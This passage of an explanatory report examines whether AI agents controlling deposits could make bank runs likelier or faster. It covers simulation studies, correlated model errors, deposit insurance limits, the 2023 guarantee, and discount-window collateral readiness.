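Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point at a spillover rate of about 0.10, where the rate measures how strongly bad news about SVB reaches First Republic's depositors. They write that First Republic usually survived below this rate and usually failed above it. They found the same tipping point when depositors followed a simple formula, so it doesn't depend on the language model. But the tipping point seems less sharp than they suggest. With shared accounts and contacts, First Republic failed in 13 of 20 simulations even without any spillover, and at a rate of 0.15 it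 failed in only 35% to 55% of them.

Some of the contagion also comes from the instructions, because the basic prompt lists worried neighbors and recent withdrawals as reasons to leave.

In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, accepted by the journal *Management Science*, Kazinnik tested which messages calm simulated depositors. She used a language model to simulate people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. Each had some uninsured deposits and saw a viral post urging everyone to withdraw their money because of a run on another local bank. Some then saw another message, such as an email from their own bank, a text from their contact there, or a headline in which the president or the Fed chair called the banks sound.

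To check the answers, she put the same questions to 1,200 Americans in March 2025, according to the study's online appendix. She then fed the estimated willingness to withdraw into a model of 600 people, each connected to about eight others, to see how far a run would spread.

Direct, personal messages from the bank substantially reduced the number of simulated customers who intended to withdraw, if the messages were strongly reassuring and said explicitly that the bank would survive. Better news did not reassure one customer, who said, "That tweet scared me, even though the news says things are fine."

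A bank could prepare such messages in advance and send them within minutes. But people may act differently in a panic than they say they would in a survey. The messages were also written for people. An AI agent might move the money before its owner has read the email, and it might respond less to a friendly tone than to facts it can check, such as how much cash the bank has.

### Would agents built on one model make the same mistake?

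Millions of customers' agents may run on only a few language models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) explains why this reliance on a few models could be dangerous even if each agent rarely makes mistakes.

Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 5% chance of wrongly emptying an account on any given day. If their mistakes are independent, they empty about 50 accounts on a typical day and hardly ever more than 80. If they instead share a model that misreads the news on one day in twenty, they empty no accounts on nineteen days and all 1,000 on the other, which is a bank run even though the daily average is the same.

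Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve System, prove a general version of this. They look at the average outcome over the worst share *q* of cases. As the number of agents grows, this approaches

*Mp*/*q* + *μ*

where *p* is the probability of a shared error, which must be no greater than *q*, *M* is the damage it does, and *μ* is the average damage from each agent's separate errors. For example, let separate errors remove 2% of a bank's deposits, and let a shared error remove another 50% on one day in a hundred. Over the worst 5% of days, the average loss is 0.5 × 0.01/0.05 + 0.02, or 12% of deposits. Without the shared error it would be 2%. More agents make the separate errors more predictable, but the shared error stays as large as before.

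Using many different models would reduce this danger but might not remove it. If each agent adds a fraction *λ* of the others' average withdrawals to its own, the average withdrawal rises from *μ* to *μ*/(1 − *λ*). With *μ* at 2% of deposits, agents that react only weakly to each other (*λ* = 0.2) withdraw 2.5%. If trouble makes them react strongly (*λ* = 0.9), they withdraw 20%, even though each uses a different model.

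These are all calculations with made-up numbers, and nobody knows how often language models make the same mistake about a bank. The experiments suggest that the frequency depends on the situation. In *Ex Machina*, copies of one model disagreed when the choice was close but made the same choice when it was clear. Shared mistakes therefore seem most likely when the evidence looks clear but is wrong, as with a convincing forgery of a bank's announcement. FRAIL used the same model for all fifteen depositors, so it can't show whether a mixture of models would have been safer.

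Programs may also learn to act together without being told to. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), simulated trading programs learned to create price bubbles and profit from them without communicating.

Lee also co-wrote *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), which had a more reassuring result. The study repeated classic experiments on herding, in which investors follow the crowd instead of their own information. The language models herded less than people and relied mainly on their own information. However, they could be led to follow the crowd when the researchers explicitly told them to maximize profit and following it was profitable. Many customers would give their agent such an instruction.

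Less herding should help against false rumors, but it protects less against runs. In a herding experiment, other people's choices are only clues about what an investment is worth, while in a run each withdrawal also makes staying more dangerous. An agent that gives no weight to the crowd's opinion may still calculate that it has to withdraw because others are withdrawing.

### More runs, or only faster ones?

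These experiments examine how likely a run is once agents control the money, but none measures how fast it would happen. A round in FRAIL could represent a second or a day, and the bank cannot fail before the third round because it can pay out no more than 3.75 units per round.

FRAIL shows that capable models can destroy a bank that would have survived if they had all kept their money in it, even without bad news to start the run. The danger seems greatest when the bank really can fail, the agents see no backstop, and they can watch each other withdraw. The simulations don't show that agents are more prone to run than people. FRAIL had no human players for comparison, and people might also have caused its bank to fail.

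Speed may nevertheless affect likelihood, because an agent that checks its bank more often has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that an agent decides every hour whether to stay and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly leaving each time. Over 30 days, the chance that it leaves at least once is

1 − 0.999^720

or about 51%. Someone who thinks about their bank once a month, and is just as reliable each time, has a chance of 0.1%. This exaggerates the problem, since an agent that sees the same facts will usually reach the same decision. But it means that FRAIL's repeated draws are more than a quirk of the experiment. Developers could reduce the risk by having agents reconsider only when something important has changed.

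In the simulated fund, every language model investor waited when waiting was the better choice regardless of what the others did. This is the most encouraging result for the backstops. A backstop that made waiting the better choice for bank depositors regardless of what others did, and that agents could verify before deciding, might prevent a run no matter how fast they could withdraw.

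## Can deposit insurance stop a run that takes minutes?

Deposit insurance already makes it safe for most bank customers to leave their money in place, whatever other depositors do. Someone with $80,000 at an insured American bank gets it all back even if the bank fails, whether the other customers leave in a week or a minute. Insurance can work with no response time because it removes the reason to run before a run begins.

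Depositors have to believe the promise, though, and an AI agent might examine it more closely than a person would. The FDIC has fully protected every insured deposit since 1933, and the US Treasury backs its insurance fund, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) explains. But at the end of 2025 the fund held $153.9 billion, or 1.42% of insured deposits, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). An agent that considered only that percentage might wrongly decide to withdraw its user's money.

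### What the limit leaves out

More than 99% of American deposit accounts were under the $250,000 insurance limit in December 2022, according to the FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023). But the few accounts above the limit held about $8 trillion in uninsured deposits in the third quarter of 2025. This total is inferred from ABA Banking Journal (2025), which reports that uninsured deposits grew by $88.6 billion, or 1.1%, that quarter. They grew by another $214.7 billion in the fourth quarter.

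The size of the insurance fund implies about $10.8 trillion of insured deposits, so by this rough method a little over 40% of the total was uninsured. Brookings put the share at 39% for March 2025. The share peaked at 46.6% in 2021, the highest since 1949.

The limits in the European Union (€100,000) and the United Kingdom (£120,000) are worth less than the American one. Britain also covers up to £1.4 million for six months after events such as the sale of a home, but that does little for businesses. A British company with £5 million at one bank has nearly 98% of it uninsured.

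Insurance therefore works instantly for nearly all households but hardly at all for the corporate treasurers who pulled their companies' money out of Silicon Valley Bank. In March 2023, American officials tried to extend the same protection to those treasurers while runs were under way.

### The guarantee of March 12, 2023

When an American bank fails, the FDIC may not protect uninsured depositors if that would increase the loss to its fund. The systemic risk exception lets it do so anyway, but several bodies have to agree:

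- At least two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it in writing.
- The Treasury Secretary must consult the President, and then find that the cheapest resolution would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that the proposed action would reduce the harm.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes in *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) how this happened over the weekend after SVB failed. To gather information, examiners asked other banks how much money was leaving and what they could still borrow against, and Treasury staff met venture capitalists and asset managers. Lawyers at several agencies revised the documents. Both boards voted unanimously, and on Sunday the Treasury Secretary signed one decision for SVB and another for Signature.

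The process took "roughly 2 days". That is quick for so many people, but the bank with $60 million of deposits at risk in the earlier example lasts only 66 minutes if deposits leave at a rate of 1 per hour. Even a faster vote would not have saved SVB. The exception applies only once a bank has failed, and its purpose was to protect other banks.

The FDIC estimates that covering the uninsured deposits cost $16.7 billion, and charged it to 110 banks that each had more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits. GAO's figures for deposits at the two banks imply that uninsured depositors would have lost about 10% of their uninsured money without the guarantee. A company with wages to pay might have been hurt more by losing access to the other 90% for a few weeks.

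The guarantee covered only SVB and Signature. Anyone with uninsured money at another bank had to guess whether the same officials would vote for another guarantee, and many evidently withdrew it rather than wait. Most of the runs in the payments data came on the Monday after the announcement. On March 22 the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, told senators she had not considered insuring all deposits. A day later she said the government was prepared to take further action if necessary. First Republic's uninsured depositors could not have known in March that JPMorgan would take over all the deposits in May and that they would lose nothing.

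The guarantee probably helped. GAO found that withdrawals from banks outside the largest 25 slowed within a week and stabilized the week after. But the cost of insuring against default by banks similar to SVB kept rising until the end of March. The Fed also announced an emergency lending program on the same Sunday as the guarantee, so GAO could not separate the effects of the two.

### Why a wider guarantee needs Congress

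In 2008 the FDIC used the systemic risk exception much more broadly. Its Transaction Account Guarantee program gave unlimited insurance to accounts that paid no interest at every bank that did not opt out, so depositors didn't have to guess whether their bank would qualify. These accounts mostly belonged to businesses and local governments.

Congress ended this option in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act restricted the exception to banks that the FDIC has already taken over. The act also provided temporary authority to insure transaction accounts, which has since expired. It still lets the FDIC guarantee the debts of solvent banks during a crisis, but Congress must first approve the program by joint resolution. Congress gave that approval in advance in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but it lapsed at the end of the year without the FDIC having used it.

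Some members of Congress want to restore the 2008 program as a standing option. A bill by Representative Andy Barr, a Republican, would let the Treasury Secretary order the FDIC to start such a guarantee (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Maxine Waters, a Democrat, proposed a version lasting nine months, according to American Banker's *Deposit insurance reform momentum slows in House*. Under either proposal, officials would not have to wait for a vote in Congress, but they would still have to notice the run and decide to act, unless the guarantee widened automatically.

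### Insuring more before a run

A higher permanent limit would need no decision during a run. The FDIC compared three designs after the 2023 failures:

| Option | Effect on runs | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Limited coverage: one limit for all accounts, possibly higher than today's | Small, because the largest accounts remain uninsured | The danger from large depositors stays |
| Unlimited coverage: every deposit insured in full | Nearly eliminates them | Depositors stop caring about risk; money may flood in from other investments; banks pay much more for insurance |
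| Targeted coverage: much more insurance for business payment accounts | Large relative to the cost | Hard to define which accounts qualify and to stop people from gaming the definition |

With unlimited coverage, the deposit insurance fund would have to be 70% to 80% larger to keep the same ratio to insured deposits. Based on its size at the end of 2025, the fund would need another $108 billion to $123 billion, even if no new deposits arrived.

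The FDIC favored targeted coverage for business payment accounts. Businesses find it difficult to spread a payment account over many banks, and because they use the account to pay bills, they seldom weigh the bank's risk against its return as an investor would. When a business loses access to its account, its employees and suppliers suffer too.

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Main Street Depositor Protection Act* (2026), takes this approach. The FDIC would choose an extra amount of insurance, between $250,000 and $5 million per depositor, for transaction accounts that pay no interest. The bill would exclude the biggest banks, which regulators class as globally systemically important. For ten years, banks with up to $10 billion in assets would not pay higher premiums for the wider coverage.

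ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the bill allowed coverage of up to $10 million. American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try* reports that many small banks feared the premiums, and that the largest banks objected to paying more for insurance their own customers would not get. The bill was still pending in the Senate in the spring, according to the Independent Community Bankers of America, a lobby group (ICBA, 2026). The limit was still $250,000 at the end of July.

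How much $5 million would help depends on who holds the deposits. Take the bank that has $60 million of uninsured deposits and can raise $40 million, and suppose that all the deposits are in accounts that would qualify:

- If six companies each have $10 million above the current limit, the extra insurance halves the uninsured total to $30 million. The bank can pay that at any speed.
- If one company has the whole $60 million, $55 million remains uninsured. At a rate of 1 per hour, the bank lasts 78 minutes instead of 66.

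Even the first result may be too optimistic, because the six companies might also withdraw their insured money, as many of the largest depositors apparently did in 2023. They would then take out $61.5 million, and the higher limit would give the bank no extra time.

The bill would therefore do most for companies whose whole balance fits under the new limit. These are the small and medium-sized firms that mostly lacked the staff to run quickly in 2023 but might run quickly with an AI agent. The bill looks better suited to preventing a future run by agents than a repeat of SVB's. An amendment that Waters filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in July would have gone much further, insuring the transaction accounts of businesses and similar organizations for up to $100 million. It would have fully covered a balance the size of Signature's average withdrawal, $11.6 million, but not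 the $3.3 billion that the stablecoin issuer Circle kept at SVB.

### Does more insurance make banks take more risk?

Moral hazard means taking more risk because somebody else will bear the loss. A fully insured depositor has no reason to ask what the bank does with the money. The bank can then make risky loans without paying more for its deposits, and its owners keep the profit if the loans go well. GAO reviewed 18 studies and interviewed four academics, who generally agreed that protecting all deposits can encourage moral hazard.

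AI agents could make the problem worse. A failing bank can attract new deposits just below the insurance limit by offering high interest rates, and the insured depositors needn't care why it pays so well. An agent told to find the best insured rate would find that bank within seconds. The money that Slok predicts will slowly leave low-interest deposits could then go to some of the weakest banks.

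Uninsured depositors did a poor job of monitoring their banks in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank's customers did almost nothing about its published losses until they rushed to withdraw their money in a single day. The FDIC's report calls runs a costly form of discipline, although it accepts that the fear of a run may restrain managers and that withdrawals sometimes force unsafe banks to close.

Shareholders and bondholders can do some of the monitoring instead, and they cannot withdraw their money in a panic. The March 2023 guarantee did not protect them, so investors in other banks still have a reason to monitor those banks. The FDIC suggests requiring banks to issue more long-term debt for this purpose. Banks may not choose to, since insurance makes deposits a cheaper source of money.

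Keeping the insurance limit low doesn't avoid moral hazard if depositors expect a rescue anyway. The Congressional Research Service worries that officials may have "itchy trigger fingers", and that customers may expect them to rescue depositors only at large banks. Monthly data from Caglio and colleagues fit this second concern. In early 2023, uninsured deposits grew faster, and insured deposits more slowly, at the very largest banks than at other large banks. But fear of losses could also explain this, since depositors may have thought the largest banks were safer even without a rescue.

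Moral hazard is a good reason to charge banks for the extra insurance and supervise them more closely, but a weaker reason to leave payroll accounts uninsured. The owners of those accounts have not shown that they can discipline a bank without causing it to fail.

One of the FDIC's arguments for insuring small depositors is that they lack the time and expertise to examine a bank. AI might change that, because a single developer could now analyze every bank's accounts on behalf of millions of customers. If the customers' agents moved money out gradually as a bank weakened, its managers would have an early warning and time to respond. But if the agents all waited for the same warning sign before moving it, they would cause a run.

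### Splitting deposits to keep them insured

A company can insure far more than $250,000 today by dividing its money among banks, and deposit-splitting networks will do this for it. Suppose a company puts $10 million in a bank that belongs to one of these networks. The network places the money at 40 banks in parts of no more than $250,000 each, and those banks or others in the network send back $10 million of their own customers' money, also in small parts. The company deals with one bank and is fully insured, and the bank still has $10 million to lend. Regulators call deposits exchanged in this way reciprocal deposits.

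If a bank holds more than a certain amount of such deposits, regulators treat the excess as brokered, which brings restrictions. Congress loosened these rules in July 2026, giving small banks more room to compete for large corporate and municipal depositors, according to Williams (2026), in *Community banks notch rare victory in housing package*. The proposal that the ICBA described in the spring would have raised the cap for community banks from 20% of liabilities to between 30% and 50%. Eugene Ludwig, a former bank regulator who co-founded the company behind the largest network, welcomed the law but wants it to spur broader protection for depositors (Ludwig (2026), in *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks*).

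An AI agent could also spread a company's money across banks without a network. It might keep a small working balance at the company's main bank and refill it by instant payment from accounts elsewhere, which would remove much of the inconvenience that has kept businesses from spreading their money. Insuring a balance of $11.6 million would take 47 banks. Insuring Circle's $3.3 billion would have taken 13,200, and the United States had only 4,336 FDIC-insured institutions at the end of 2025. Even using all of them, an agent could insure no more than about $1.1 billion for one company this way.

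Runs become less likely if agents split balances across banks in calm times, because each bank then has fewer deposits at risk. But if agents split balances only when bad news arrives, they cause a run by moving everything above the insurance limit at once. Depositors may have done something like this in the first quarter of 2023. PYMNTS's *Is Fed and FDIC Data on Dropping Bank Deposits a Blip* reports that uninsured deposits fell by $663.3 billion that quarter while insured deposits rose by $255 billion. The totals don't show how much of the increase came from depositors splitting their balances.

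Splitting deposits also leaves a company with dozens of open accounts, so its agent can move money out of any one bank immediately. In Rajan and Ruaño's simulations, customers with accounts at two banks helped spread a run from one to the other. Full insurance should weaken that effect, but it is still unclear how these arrangements behave in a fast run. A bill in the Congressional Record would order the FDIC to study, among other things, how banks use reciprocal deposits during stress.

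### Getting insured money back in time

Insurance protects depositors from losing money but not from having to wait for it. Regulators closed SVB on a Friday morning, and the FDIC promised insured customers access by Monday. A company that had to pay wages that Friday would have been better off withdrawing on Thursday, even if the FDIC had insured every dollar.

A bank closure would usually do an insured household little harm, but leaving the bank also takes little effort if an agent moves the money. Suppose an insured customer thinks there is a 5% chance that the bank will close tomorrow, and a day without the account would cost $20 in late fees and trouble. The expected cost of staying is $1. Hardly anybody would spend an hour moving their money to save $1, but an agent might if it could do it in seconds for free.

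This matters more where payouts are slower. If each day without access costs $20, a British customer who waits seven days loses $140, so the same 5% risk means an expected loss of $7. The wait can be longer in the European Union, where the limit is seven working days.

The FDIC usually avoids a payout by moving accounts to another bank. ABA Banking Journal reported, for example, that regulators closed United Fidelity Bank in Indiana on Friday, November 27, 2026, and First-Citizens agreed to take over substantially all its deposits. If no bank takes the accounts, the FDIC has to work out how much of each customer's money it insures. Its rules require banks with at least two million deposit accounts to have systems that can do this within 24 hours of a failure. SVB and Signature had too few accounts for the rule to apply, although they had far more uninsured money than most banks.

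Quick access to guaranteed deposits may not be enough to stop a run either. According to Investment Executive, the FDIC's researchers suggest that customers kept withdrawing money from SVB and Signature after the guarantee partly because they were unsure how and when the banks would emerge from temporary bridge banks. The researchers also think withdrawals might have been larger without the guarantee.

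An agent instructed to avoid any disruption might leave for the same reason. It could instead keep a week's expenses at a second bank in calm times. A short delay at the first bank would then do its customer little harm, and the insured balance could stay there.

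## Can the central bank lend fast enough?

Deposit insurance covers little of the money that large companies keep in banks. When those companies rush to withdraw it, their bank needs cash, and the Federal Reserve can create as much as it is willing to lend. But it lends only against collateral, and getting the collateral ready usually takes far longer than making the loan. A well-prepared bank can borrow from the discount window within a few minutes, according to the Dallas Fed, but an unprepared one may need weeks.

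### How long each step takes

| Step | Time it takes | Possible before a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the legal agreements, after a lawyer's review and a board vote | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Pledging Treasury bonds | Same day | Yes |
| Moving securities to the Fed from another institution | Hours, or until the next day if they miss a deadline | Yes |
| Pledging loans for the first time, including the Fed's valuation | Weeks | Yes |
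| Requesting the money | Minutes | No |
| Receiving the money | That evening, or earlier if the bank asks | No |

A bank has to sign the legal agreement only once, because it covers all later loans. A bank can pledge Treasuries late in the day and still borrow that day. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, considers this critical for financial stability (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's discount window supports market liquidity, Jefferson says*).

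The Fed lends less against collateral than the collateral is worth. The gap, called a margin or haircut, is small for Treasuries and can be large for business loans. Since July 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Updated Collateral Margins Including New Display Now in Effect* (2026) has listed the lowest, average and highest margins on past pledges of each kind of loan. A bank can therefore estimate how much it could borrow against its loans before it pledges them.

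Banks now submit more than 60% of loan requests online, and over 1,600 institutions have registered to do so, according to the Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Modernization*. Banks can borrow until Fedwire closes, generally at 7 p.m. Eastern time. A bank can ask to receive the money before the usual evening payment (Gibson 2026, *Replacing the Glass*). It may also overdraw its Fed account during the day, within limits, so it can continue to pay customers until the loan arrives.

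The online portal is open only to healthy banks, which borrow under the Fed's primary credit program, and to small banks with seasonal needs. Weaker banks have to use secondary credit, which costs half a percentage point more, and must still request it by telephone. A bank that the Fed downgrades during a run would therefore lose access to the fastest way of borrowing.

### SVB's collateral was in the wrong place

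At the end of 2022, SVB had $25.9 billion of unused collateral at the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco but only $5.3 billion at the Fed. The Federal Home Loan Banks are eleven regional lenders, owned by their members, that Congress created to support housing finance. Scott and Kortje (2025), in *Lender of Last Resort*, describe how SVB tried to borrow on Thursday, March 9:

1. SVB asked the home loan bank for $20 billion. Unlike the Fed, a home loan bank cannot create money, and it was too late in the day to raise that much by selling bonds.
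2. SVB then asked it to send $20 billion of the collateral to the Fed. The home loan bank first had to recalculate how much collateral it needed for SVB's existing loans, and could not finish that day.
3. SVB turned to BNY Mellon, which held some of its government securities, and asked it to send $20 billion of them to the Fed. BNY Mellon's own deadline had passed, but it agreed to make an exception.
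4. The Fed wanted a small test transfer first. There was no time for one before Fedwire closed at 7 p.m., and the Fed declined to keep the system open.

SVB ended the day about $958 million overdrawn. The securities reached the Fed on Friday morning, but by then customers were trying to withdraw another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank before it opened.

It is still unclear why the Fed didn't extend the deadline. Scott and Kortje cite a report that the Fed's Board of Governors learned of the run only at 3 p.m., which left four hours to arrange an extension. SVB could have avoided the last obstacle by making a test transfer before the run. *Where Collateral Sleeps*, by Gorton, Ross and Ross, cites the Fed's own review, which found that SVB had never made one.

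The missing $20 billion would have covered Thursday's shortfall about twenty times over, but only a fifth of what customers wanted to withdraw on Friday. To pay everyone, SVB needed to borrow about $101 billion, and it already owed the home loan bank $13 billion. Its accounts for the end of 2022 show bonds with a market value of $76 billion and loans of $74 billion. If lenders had advanced 95% of the bonds' market value, SVB would still have had to borrow 57 cents against each dollar of its loans to cover both the new borrowing and the existing debt.

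SVB may well have owned enough collateral to get through Friday. But it would have had to borrow about $42 billion of what it needed against loans, which take weeks to pledge, so extending Thursday's deadline could not have solved the problem.

Whether the Fed should have lent so much is a separate question. Scott and Kortje consider SVB solvent. But SVB had not deducted $15.1 billion of losses on its bonds from its equity, which was only about $16 billion. California's regulator cited both insolvency and a lack of cash when it closed the bank.

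### Signature and First Republic did get loans

On Friday, March 10, the Fed kept Fedwire open late so that Signature could pledge collateral and borrow. Withdrawal requests kept coming over the weekend, and the Fed rejected some of the loans Signature offered as collateral because the borrowers had foreign partners. The Fed generally avoids foreign borrowers' loans because it may be unable to enforce its claim abroad. By Sunday afternoon, Signature had $7.9 billion of withdrawal requests and $3 billion of liquid assets.

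In 2021 and 2022, Signature had planned to use loans it had made to investment funds as collateral at the New York Fed, but the Fed would not accept them, according to *Bank Failures and Contagion* (2024), a Group of Thirty report by a panel that included several former central bank governors. Signature could have used the time before the run to find other collateral.

First Republic borrowed far more, up to $109 billion from the discount window alone. The loans kept it open for seven weeks, but they cost more than it earned on its mortgages, and it failed. First Republic accounted for most of the window's record lending that spring. ABA Banking Journal reports that borrowing by all other banks returned to its historical average within three weeks of the first failures.

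### Lending against bonds at face value

The Fed announced its Bank Term Funding Program on Sunday, March 12, three days after the run on SVB began. Banks could borrow for up to a year against Treasuries and similar bonds, which the Fed counted at face value rather than market price.

The made-up bank could borrow the full $40 million from the new program against its bonds, which would sell for only $34 million. With its cash, it could then pay out $50 million, compared with $42.3 million if it used the discount window.

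Defenders of such lending can argue that the bank realizes the $6 million loss only if it has to sell its assets, and that a run should not make a bank fail if it could otherwise have held them.

But the bank has only $5 million of equity, and the Fed would be lending it $6 million more than its collateral would sell for. The low price also reflects a real cost to the bank, because the bonds pay less interest than it might soon have to pay its depositors. A similar gap contributed to First Republic's failure. The Group of Thirty warns that a central bank may lose money on such loans if many borrowers are in danger of failing, and in 2023 the Treasury set aside $25 billion to cover possible losses.

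The program therefore supplied cash and let banks postpone losses, as its supporters and critics had described. Postponement could be enough for a bank with loyal depositors, because a bond's price rises toward its face value as maturity approaches, but a one-year loan only delayed the losses of a bank whose depositors wanted market interest rates.

Face-value lending would not have saved SVB either. Its remaining bonds had a book value of about $91 billion, and borrowing that much against them would still have left it about $10 billion short on Friday.

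Much of the later borrowing had little to do with runs. Some banks borrowed from the program and left the money in their accounts at the Fed, which paid 5.4% interest, more than the loans cost. This helped push the total to $168 billion, according to *Fed Balance Sheet QT* (2025), from the financial blog Wolf Street. The Fed raised the program's interest rate in January 2024 and stopped making new loans that March.

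### Why banks avoid the discount window

Banks fear that borrowing from the Fed will make them look weak. This fear, called stigma, can make a bank wait too long to borrow or keep it from preparing to borrow at all.

The Fed names individual borrowers only after two years, but it publishes its total lending every week. Bowman points out that markets may be able to work out from the totals who has borrowed. AI agents could do the same for every depositor. If the agents took borrowing as a sign of trouble, a loan meant to stop a run could make the run worse.

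In *A Reset on Liquidity Regulation*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames regulation for part of the problem. He says banks learned to use up all their other sources of funding before going to the Fed, so borrowing from it became a real sign of trouble.

The stigma of borrowing from the Fed's discount window is hard to measure. Researchers sometimes infer it from banks paying more to borrow from each other than the Fed would charge. Scott objects in *Statement on Stigma and the Discount Window* that these loans need no collateral, so a bank may have good reason to pay extra for them. In the Federal Reserve's *January 2026 Senior Financial Officer Survey Results* (2026), banks' average stated willingness to use the window was 4.1 out of 5 if their own troubles made other funding more expensive. But only 35 banks answered, most of those surveyed were small, and banks may overstate their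 willingness when they aren't facing a run.

Many banks prefer to borrow from the Federal Home Loan Banks rather than the central bank, and Home Loan Bank lending doubled in the year to March 2023. This works well enough in ordinary times, but in a fast run a bank's best collateral is pledged to a lender that may not be able to raise the money that day. A Home Loan Bank also has first claim on a failed member's assets, which makes other lenders more cautious.

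American policy on preparing banks to use the discount window has been inconsistent. *Fed fractures post-SVB consensus on emergency liquidity* (Kirkel and Xiao, 2026) reports that new Fed supervisory principles in January 2026 favored funding from the home loan banks over such preparation. By August, the Fed was working with the home loan banks to simplify pledging collateral to both. This would help with the second step of SVB's failed attempt, but only if collateral could move within minutes.

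### How many banks are ready?

| US banks at year-end | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 5,075 | 4,940 | 4,824 |
| Signed up for the window | 3,641 | 3,561 | 3,900 |
| With collateral pledged | 1,742 | 1,739 | 1,996 |
| What they could borrow against it | $1.81 trillion | $1.94 trillion | $2.63 trillion |

According to the Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Readiness*, whose figures include American branches of foreign banks, four in five banks had signed up to use the discount window by the end of 2023, but only 41% had pledged any collateral. The amount they could borrow rose by 35% in 2023, the year of the runs, but was still only about a third of the $7.5 trillion of uninsured deposits that the Group of Thirty counted. One bank also cannot borrow against another's collateral.

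Weekends are a growing problem because depositors can send money through FedNow on a Saturday night, but the Fed makes discount window loans only on business days. A bank facing a run over the weekend would have to manage with the money in its Fed account and any overdraft the Fed allowed. The Fed is considering opening the window on Sundays and weekday holidays once Fedwire opens on those days. Of the 35 banks it surveyed, 16 thought this important, 12 did not, and seven lacked the information to judge.

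Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, worries about a run by AI agents that starts at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. He told Banking Dive that only the Fed could stop such a run on a medium-sized bank, and that it could not do so using the bank's accounts from three months earlier. He wants banks to use common open-source software that would show the Fed at all times which assets each bank could pledge. That would help officials decide sooner, but it would not give the Fed a legal claim on those assets.

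Scott and Kortje recommend longer hours for the systems that move collateral, instant transfers, and better coordination between the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. A Senate bill would require testing and modernization of the discount window, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed updates BIC program as part of discount window modernization* (2026).

The main dispute in 2026 is about the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to meet 30 days of estimated withdrawals. Assets pledged at the discount window count toward the ratio only if they would count anyway, so a bank gets no credit for pledging business loans.

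Bessent wants a bank's liquidity to include what it could borrow from the Fed, up to a cap that might depend on how much it had borrowed before. For example, if the cap were the lower of $20 million and five times recent borrowing, a bank that had recently borrowed $2 million could count $10 million. Banks would then have a reason to use the Fed's discount window in calm times, which might make borrowing from it look less alarming.

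FDIC chairman Travis Hill floated a similar change in June but acknowledged that the problem of stigma remained unsolved (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*). By October a change was imminent, according to *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* (Bautzer, 2026). Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, planned to argue that the change would be "unwise" (Koroes, 2026, *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform*).

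If banks responded to the change by holding less cash and relying on the discount window instead, they would need a loan sooner in a fast run. They would be safer only if the Fed could reliably lend by then.

### Collateral for every dollar that could run

Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed that central banks act as a "pawnbroker for all seasons". A pawnbroker lends a known sum against a watch without asking about the customer's finances. In King's scheme, a bank would have to bring its assets to the central bank beforehand and learn how much it could borrow against each. The total would have to cover all its deposits and short-term debts. Deposit insurance and the liquidity coverage ratio would then be unnecessary. Paul Tucker, King's former deputy, also supports the scheme.

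The Group of Thirty, whose panel included King, recommends a milder version in which banks would have to cover only "runnable" liabilities. These exclude insured deposits, debt maturing in more than a year and a few other items. Deposit insurance would remain, and banks would still hold some liquid assets.

Suppose the made-up bank has mostly business customers, so $60 million of its $95 million in deposits is uninsured. The Fed lends the bank 95% of the market value of its bonds and 80% of the value of its loans.

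| Asset | Value today ($ million) | Cash it can provide ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 10 |
| Bonds | 34 | 32.3 |
| Loans | 50 | 40 |
| Total | 94 | 82.3 |

Cash and bonds provide $42.3 million, so the bank needs another $17.7 million to meet the Group of Thirty's requirement. It can get this by pledging about $22 million of its loans. If every uninsured depositor then withdraws their money, the bank pays them with its cash and a $50 million loan from the Fed. It can do this whether the run takes a week or an hour, as long as the loan arrives before the cash runs out.

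King's version is harder to meet. Even after pledging everything, the bank can raise only $82.3 million against $95 million of deposits. It would have to replace $12.7 million of deposits with equity or long-term debt. If that funding cost three percentage points more than deposits, the bank would pay an extra $380,000 a year, nearly 8% of its equity.

A bank could publish how much collateral it had pledged to the Fed, as the Group of Thirty suggests. AI agents could compare this figure with the bank's uninsured deposits and see that everyone could get their money, which would remove most of the reason to run. But the agents would need recent figures and confidence that the Fed would lend. Under current rules, each Reserve Bank can refuse a request, even from a bank with plenty of collateral.

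The requirement would also need a margin for insured deposits, since some large customers withdrew those too in 2023. If a tenth of the made-up bank's insured money left with the rest, the bank would need another $3.5 million, which it could borrow against about $4.4 million more in pledged loans. A Bloomberg opinion piece republished by Advisor Perspectives cites the danger of AI tools moving money automatically and proposes a stricter rule, under which each bank's liquid assets and borrowing capacity at the Fed would have to cover all its on-demand deposits and any other funding due within a month.

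### Would it cost too much?

Bankers object that a requirement to pledge more collateral would raise their costs without making the system safer. ABA Banking Journal argues that most banks are already ready to use the discount window. Most have done the paperwork, but fewer than half had pledged collateral by the end of 2023. The journal also reports that banks that had used the window pledged about 12% of their assets, up from 5% before the pandemic.

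The Group of Thirty estimated how many banks would have had too little collateral at the end of 2022. Before haircuts, SVB was the only one of 37 midsized banks that fell short. After haircuts, and excluding securities already pledged elsewhere, about five of the midsized banks and 30 of 931 smaller ones fell short. Among the 13 largest banks, haircuts alone left between two and five short.

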